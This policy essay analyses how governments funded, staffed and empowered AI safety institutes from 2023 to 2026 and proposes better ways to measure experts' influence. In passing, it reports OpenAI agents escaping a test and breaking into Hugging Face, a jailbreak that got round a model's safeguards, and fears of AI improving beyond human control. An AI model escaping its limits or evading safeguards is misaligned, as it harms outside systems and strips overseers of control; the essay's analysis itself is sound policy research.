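Two facts do not fit this reading. At the summits, "safety" was used less often, and uses of "security" did not make up the difference. Loss of control also did not fade as a concern in Britain, where the institute continued to fund alignment research. Leicht had warned that the same policies under a new label would fool nobody, but he had in mind advocates who rename their own cause. In Britain, ministers chose the new label themselves and continued the funding.

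The survival of a testing programme is also weaker evidence of experts' influence than it seems. Security services want to know for their own reasons whether a model can help build a weapon, so they might have kept the tests going even if no experts had argued for them.

The enthusiasm of 2023 may also have been mostly talk, leaving little to lose in 2025. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes this argument about companies, which spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and then proved fickle. The same argument could apply to governments. The Biden administration announced an institute that had no money of its own, and Sunak announced one that had no legal powers and was funded with money originally meant for spreading AI.

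American appropriations, Canadian funding and the mandates in Brussels and Seoul had not moved by the end of 2023, but they all rose in 2024. If 2023 had been mostly talk, official language should have spiked that year while the other series stayed near zero both then and later. Washington also had actual policies to undo. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Trump's first year as "systematically dismantling" his predecessor's safety efforts, and the reporting duty was the most important of them.

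The idea that the experts' influence survived as national security work best explains the money, staff and mandates, especially in Britain. The idea that 2023 was mostly talk fits the summit declarations, but not what governments built the following year. The idea that cuts are only delayed explains the least, because governments had several chances to cut the budgets and mostly did not.

### The rise of 2026

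On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the year's decisions came before both events:

| Decision in 2026 | Date | After Mythos? | After the break-in? |
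|---|---|---|---|
| Australia opens its institute | Early 2026 | No | No |
| Trump asks Congress to more than double CAISI's budget | Before 7 April | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to American testing | 5 May | Yes | No |
| Trump signs the order on early access to models | 2 June | Yes | No |
| Germany decides to create an institute | 8 June | Yes | No |
| Canada doubles its commitment to its institute | June | Yes | No |
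| Canada promises C$150 million to LawZero | September | Yes | Yes |
| Britain tables powers over AI companies | 19 October | Yes | Yes |
| Britain promises £120 million more for UK AISI | 24 October | Yes | Yes |

Events best explain the timing of most of these decisions. On 20 March the White House published a plan for AI legislation that left companies largely free, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. By 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had told an interviewer that future models should be "proven safe" before release, like a new drug.

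However, David Sacks, the AI czar who had championed deregulation, left in late March. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* reports that two officials more concerned about security, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, took over his role. His departure and the announcement of Mythos came too close together for dates alone to separate their effects. The content of the June order suggests that Mythos mattered more. The order deals mainly with hacking and provides for classified tests of models' hacking ability, whereas new officials who just preferred more control would probably have covered other dangers too. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) also says that concerns over Mythos triggered the order.

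Mythos had less effect in London. The government's legislative programme of 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, contained no AI bill. The break-in had a clearer effect. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, cited it in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ministers proposed legal powers six weeks later. But Britain also had a new prime minister by July, so, as with Sacks, the cause is hard to isolate.

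Governments also took up different subjects after the break-in. The June order had focused on hacking. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). At its first meeting the group commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and asked for a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. British ministers began to discuss loss of control as something to legislate on. Agents had just escaped from a test, so officials no longer had to accept without evidence that the danger was real.

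Rivalry with China mainly limited what the American government was willing to do. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute, after objections from advisers and technology executives. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the shorter period of early access in the signed version to a compromise between officials worried about security and those who feared that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China.

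But China may also best explain the one American increase that came before Mythos. According to the Institute for Progress, the extra money in the CAISI request was partly for testing Chinese models and comparing American progress with that of other countries.

Earlier expert work shaped the form of the response more than its timing. Goldman reports that when the White House wanted to examine new models, it turned to the renamed safety institute, which had already completed more than 40 evaluations. CSIS considers the June order largely an extension of the institute's existing agreements to more agencies. Officials also considered a review process like Britain's, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Access to models before release was one of the experts' demands in 2023. Whittlestone had advised colleagues to have policies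 ready for when an incident revived political interest, and in this case governments had already tried the policy.

The experts had not managed to prepare the American government in other ways. The Institute for Progress describes a hastily assembled task force and an impromptu meeting with the heads of banks. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it. The government also improvised with tools the experts had not designed. In June it used export controls against Anthropic, and the company took two models offline for more than two weeks. Two people told CNBC that by mid-July officials were deciding which organisations could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

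It is also hard to separate the effect of events from the influence of experts. Mythos alarmed governments partly because Anthropic announced what the model could do and held it back. The model's abilities were real, but people who took such dangers seriously decided how the public would first hear of them. A company less worried about severe risks might have just sold the model.

Opponents of regulation see more deliberate influence. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk, planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepts that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI, but argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the backlash against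 them. Both could be right, since organised groups can be active on each side. But neither the US nor the UK government had imposed a slowdown by early December, so such a campaign would have failed in its main aim.

Public opinion may have given the experts some of the political influence that Leicht had found they lacked. Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group that began with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in the quarter before the American midterm elections. According to Hashim and Irwin, groups campaigning for AI safety had by then become a major source of election money. These changes came too late to explain the American decisions of May and June.

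The American series for 2026 may also be incomplete. The White House finished its framework for reviewing models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report one exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how much of the framework concerns loss of control.

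### Baselines, countries and a single index

The same budget can show a rise or a fall depending on the baseline. If Britain spreads its extra £120 million evenly over the four years to 2029/30, UK AISI will have £90 million in 2026/27. That is 80 per cent more than the early average of £50 million, but only 36 per cent more than the £66 million of 2025/26. If the new money starts in April 2027, UK AISI will have £60 million in 2026/27, which is 20 per cent above the early average but 9 per cent below the 2025/26 budget.

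The choice of starting year matters even more for American requests. In 2025 Trump proposed a deep cut to NIST research, and his next request was a sharp recovery from that. It looks like a decline when compared with 2024, because Biden had asked for an increase of $47.7 million and Trump asked for an increase of less than $20 million. Biden's figure covered more than the centre, though, so the decline is smaller than it appears.

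The answer depends just as much on the country. British funding did not collapse in 2025, but in the United States the budget request was hostile and staff at one centre expected dismissals. The EU and South Korea strengthened their laws between 2023 and 2026 without a comparable setback. Many commentators write about Washington and the summits, which probably explains why they describe a general decline.

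Adding the indicators into one index would seem to settle the matter. Suppose each "up" in the combined table counts as 1, each "flat" as 0 and each "down" as −1, and the index for a year is the average of the known cells:

| Year | All indicators | Language only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +0.69 | +1.00 | +0.56 |
| 2024 | +0.62 | −0.50 | +0.82 |
| 2025 | −0.43 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
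| 2026 | +0.36 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The first column almost exactly matches the familiar account, with strong growth in 2023, a fall in 2025 and a recovery in 2026. The other columns differ from it and from each other. The language figures were already falling in 2024, while the remaining indicators grew faster that year than in any other. Those remaining indicators fell slightly in 2025, but only because of the four American series. Without them, the average change that year is exactly zero.

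The 2026 figure for language rests on one text, the New Delhi declaration, which governments adopted two months before Mythos. A full count of that autumn's speeches could easily turn the figure positive. The index also depends on how many series of each kind it includes. Adding three more sets of speeches would make 2025 look much worse without any change in what governments did. Counting Britain's £120 million as one "up" also gives it the same weight as a few more uses of the word "risk".

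## Influence that budgets, posts and word counts do not record

Some of the strongest steps governments took on AI in 2026 cost them almost nothing, so a budget series would not show them. Other decisions may have depended on a private conversation, an adviser paid by a charity, or an unpublished test result.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a letter, issued under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). In late June Lutnick allowed trusted cyber defenders to use Mythos 5 again (Constantin 2026, *US clears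 Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

The warning behind the decision came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico account based on anonymous officials, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on 11 June that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that the administration had asked the company for feedback. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part in tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On 12 June Bessent and Cairncross met Susie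 Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and other senior officials to discuss the response.

None of these people is known as a catastrophic-risk expert, and it is unclear whether CAISI's testers advised them. Lutnick later said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), so technical staff were probably involved in the model's return.

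The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as AI czar and now co-chaired the president's science council, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and that other models had similar weaknesses, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (ANI, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

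Under preference attainment, this would count as a large success for the experts, since they had asked governments to be ready to halt exceptionally capable systems and a government had just halted two. Tracing the decision suggests they had much less influence, since the known participants were senior officials and a businessman, and the order concerned one flaw and foreign users. The experts may still have contributed indirectly, because officials who had never heard a warning about what such models could do might have left the company to fix the jailbreak.

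A budget series would have shown no effect from the controls. Congress had allowed CAISI up to $10 million for the year, and that sum stayed the same before, during and after them. The House committee proposed an extra $215 million for the bureau that enforces export controls, but it did so in May, so the proposal cannot be a result of what happened in June. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost of the controls.

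A log of government interventions would record such cases better. Each entry would list the model, the legal basis, how many days the intervention lasted, whom officials consulted and what the developer had to change. The log could also include actions with no legal basis, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers that June at the government's request. The entry for Fable 5 would have an important gap, because Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards but Axios found it unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made.

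### The letter to the prime minister

Direct access to a leader also requires little money. On 29 November 2026, the directors of UK AISI, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. He quoted it the next day to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

The directors, writing from inside the government, said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, again with great uncertainty, that if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it, which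 is the catastrophic-risk experts' central fear.

Burnham responded on 30 November, the day after he received the letter. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four principles: people must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

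None of this gave the institute more money or legal powers. The announcement mentioned £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but that came from October's Budget. The institute gained new tasks and public backing from the prime minister, which neither a budget nor a scale of legal mandates would record.

The letter probably does not account for the whole response. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter, and told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. Officials are unlikely to have prepared a Cabinet committee and four international principles overnight. The letter probably put in writing advice that he already had, and he may have wanted it partly to justify a decision he had already made, a use of experts that Haas had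 described.

Burnham credited conversations with the companies, the institute and other leaders. He also mentioned a surge in cyber-attacks, saying organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made the danger more immediate. The letter's clearest contribution may be its emphasis on AI that improves itself, although Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, said people had been urgently debating that for a month.

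Byrne had found the institute much harder to reach. On 7 September he complained to de Zoete that the Business and Trade Committee, which he chairs, had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) asked for a reply by 15 September and said public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way.

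The contrast suggests that the institute had much better access to the prime minister than Parliament had to the institute. However, the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work, which is some way from the institute's main subject. The delay also coincided with the Hugging Face break-in and the abolition of the institute's department, so staff may just have been busy. Still, the case shows that a low count of meetings doesn't always mean politicians are ignoring the experts, since here the politicians were asking for the meeting.

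A change of rank can also improve access at little cost. Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table and said this had "lifted the level of the conversation" within government, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### Private money, free credits and borrowed advisers

Public accounts also omit people who work in government but are paid by outside organizations. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group,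 almost a third of what Congress allows CAISI in a year.

Bordelon's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND helped draft Executive Order 14110, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. If that account is right, it is among the best American evidence of expert influence in the strict sense, though this influence would not appear in any federal budget for AI safety.

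Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from present harms such as bias. They also feared that rules like licensing would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If the critics are right, the money bought influence for donors and companies as much as for the experts. Defenders can reply that Congress is short of technical staff and has hosted scientists on outside fellowships since 1973. Both sides may be right, since a fellow can supply knowledge that an office badly needs and still bring a donor's priorities.

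Any count of staff needs a separate column for privately paid posts. A government that pays for a post shows some willingness to spend money on the subject. A donor-funded post is better evidence of the donor's interest than of the government's, and it may lead to later influence rather than show that the government already agrees.

The largest private contribution in Britain is the up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab, mostly as credits for using their models. This would be two-thirds of the lab's advertised backing. An obvious risk is that a lab built around two companies' products will find it hard to stop using them, and that its staff will hesitate to criticise the companies. But the lab needs capable models for its work, and buying the same access would leave less public money for scientists.

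Smaller sums can be just as hard to attribute. A March 2026 ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament concerns the Alignment Project, a consortium that is distributing up to £27 million for research with UK AISI's support. Counting the full amount as British public spending would overstate the government's commitment if other members paid part of it, but excluding it would miss research that the institute helped to organise.

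Companies also decide what access to give UK AISI. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Lack of access would make the institute less able to advise ministers about that model without changing its budget or staff.

Advisers can take their contacts to new employers, too. In a letter UK Parliament published that month, science committee chair Chi Onwurah raised concerns about Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and had advised the prime minister on AI. A staffing series would record his departure as an adviser, but not that he took his knowledge of how the government made decisions into lobbying.

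Companies may also influence the budget figures. ABC News reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A larger appropriation would then be partly OpenAI's success. A company might want a well-funded federal testing centre because it prefers voluntary tests to binding rules.

### When reports stop

Secrecy can remove evidence of influence, as CAISI's silence in 2026 shows. The centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to ABC News, the White House had still not answered specific questions about the centre by early November.

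A count of published reports would fall to zero, which could have at least three explanations. Officials may have suppressed findings that embarrassed the industry. The centre may have kept testing and sent its results privately to the White House, so its advice could be reaching more powerful people than before. Or it may have had too few people to finish reports, since it had lost staff and had no permanent director. Its influence would have fallen in the first and third cases but might have risen in the second.

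The centre could help outsiders tell these apart, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many models it tested each quarter, how many briefings it gave and which offices received them. A fall in tests would point to a loss of capacity. Steady testing with frequent briefings would suggest that officials wanted the results, although they could still ignore them.

ABC News makes a useful comparison with American car safety. Government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards, so a driver or a journalist can see what the tests found and what the government did about it. In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

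Published letters probably make experts look more influential than they are, because leaders have an incentive to release advice that supports what they want to do and to keep quiet about advice they reject. The British letter is public because Burnham asked the institute to release it. Companies can also limit the record. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe.

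### Harm prevented and proposals blocked

A testing institute's most useful work may be preventing harm that nobody then notices. In his March answer, Narayan said that UK AISI had found many weaknesses in models and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with them before release. If one of those weaknesses would have helped someone build a weapon, dealing with it could be worth far more than the institute's budget.

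However, the minister gave no figures for the number or severity of the weaknesses, and he had an interest in making the institute look effective. A repair also does not prove that the institute was needed, because the company's own testers might have found the same weakness a week later. To estimate the institute's effect, one would have to know what those testers had already found.

Mandate scores can also miss influence when a proposal is blocked. ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed in 2025 that UK AISI become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards on frontier models. That has not happened. The institute's mandate would score 1 whether ministers had never read the proposal, read and disliked it, or come close to adopting it before companies objected. Only the last case would be evidence that both the experts and the companies had influence.

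Compromises are ambiguous for the same reason. The early-access period in the American order of June 2026 was 30 days, between the 90 in the abandoned draft and the 14 that some in industry wanted. The companies might have got the period cut by 60 days, or supporters of testing might have prevented a further cut of 16. Researchers cannot tell which from the final number, but they might be able to from the drafts and the advice that accompanied each one.

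### Better measures and their costs

Better measures need more access than a budget series does. The efforts below are rough estimates for one experienced researcher.

| Measure | What it would add | Access needed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace one decision through documents | Who proposed each measure, and when | Drafts, advice to ministers, minutes and diaries | 6 to 9 months, much of it waiting |
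| Interview officials | Reasons and conversations that nobody wrote down | 20 to 30 people, some of them only after they leave office | 3 to 4 months |
| Record how tests change releases | Whether a finding altered a model or its release date | Confidential records from the institute and developers | A few hours per test, and an agreement with each company |
| Compare similar countries | What governments did where experts had less access | Mostly public records, plus some interviews | 6 to 12 months |

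Documents are the best protection against people who exaggerate their own importance, but governments can withhold the most important ones. A British department may refuse a freedom-of-information request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, and it may withhold papers on how ministers formed a policy. The American freedom-of-information law does not cover the president's closest advisers, so a researcher could not request Wiles's papers on Fable 5 until January 2034 at the earliest, five years after Trump leaves office.

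Interviews are faster, and an official can explain why a proposal disappeared. They work better if the researcher asks for dates and documents before asking who deserves credit. People interviewed soon after a decision forget less, though those still in their posts may be less frank.

A record of test results would be the easiest measure to keep up, because an official could fill in a short form after each test. The developer would first deposit a sealed list of the problems it already knew about and the changes it planned. Once the model came out, the institute would compare the list with what the developer had done:

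share of releases changed = tests that led to an unplanned change ÷ all tests

Suppose the institute ran 20 tests and developers made changes after 12, but had already planned the changes in 5 of those cases. The share would be 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 per cent. The form should also record whether a minister acted on the result, because a company's decision to fix a model is weak evidence of the experts' influence on government.

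Comparing countries is the most direct way to estimate what would have happened without the experts. Their warnings reached every government, but researchers can compare countries where the experts held official posts with countries where they could only publish and campaign.

### A study of one decision

Britain's amendment of 19 October 2026, which would give ministers powers over AI companies, is a good subject for a full study. Its text sets out several separate powers, and the period to examine is short because the government's legislative programme of 13 May contained no AI bill. Researchers would try to establish whether, without the catastrophic-risk experts, ministers would have proposed narrower powers, acted later or done nothing.

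Before opening any files, the researchers should publish the explanations they mean to test and the evidence they would expect for each.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|
| Experts shaped the powers | Institute staff or outside experts proposed them before the July break-in, and early drafts share their wording |
| The break-in was enough | Work began after July, and officials adapted existing cyber law without using the experts' proposals |
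| The new prime minister wanted them | Burnham's team asked for the powers before receiving advice on the break-in |
| Companies shaped the text | Developers asked for the change that ties the powers to essential services |

The researchers would then assess each power separately. The experts had long wanted the powers to inspect and test, but not the link to essential services. An overall verdict could hide the possibility that the powers came from the experts while companies or cyber officials limited where they apply.

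The team would first ask the Cabinet Office for successive drafts, advice to ministers and records of meetings, and build a timeline from them. It would then hold about 25 interviews: six with officials who worked on the amendment, five with institute staff, four with ministers or their advisers, three with security officials, four with companies and three with outside experts. It would accept a claim to have had an idea first only if a document or someone from another group confirmed it.

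Australia and Canada would serve as comparisons. Both have parliamentary governments and smaller institutes than Britain's, and both learned of the break-in when Britain did. If they proposed similar powers just as quickly, Britain's experts would look less important. The comparison is imperfect because officials in the three countries talk to one another, and those in Australia and Canada may have copied the British text.

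The team could weigh the evidence with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if experts were necessary ÷ chance of it if they were not)

Suppose the researchers start with even odds that experts were necessary. They find that the institute recommended compulsory testing before July, which they judge twice as likely if experts were necessary as if they were not. The first draft also copied the recommendation's wording, which they judge five times as likely. But Canada proposed similar powers that autumn, which they judge half as likely. The odds become 1 × 2 × 5 × 0.5, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. These findings and numbers are invented. In a real study, two people should choose the numbers separately, and they should judge the copied wording assuming the recommendation existed, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

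Two researchers could probably finish in nine months. At £7,000 a month each, including overheads, plus £14,000 for travel and transcripts, the study would cost £140,000, about 0.2 per cent of the £60 million Britain planned to spend on UK AISI in 2026/27. The Cabinet Office's cooperation would be harder to get than the money. Without it, the team could still do the interviews and the comparison, but might have to wait until about 2046 for the drafts, because British departments normally hand their records to the National Archives after 20 years.
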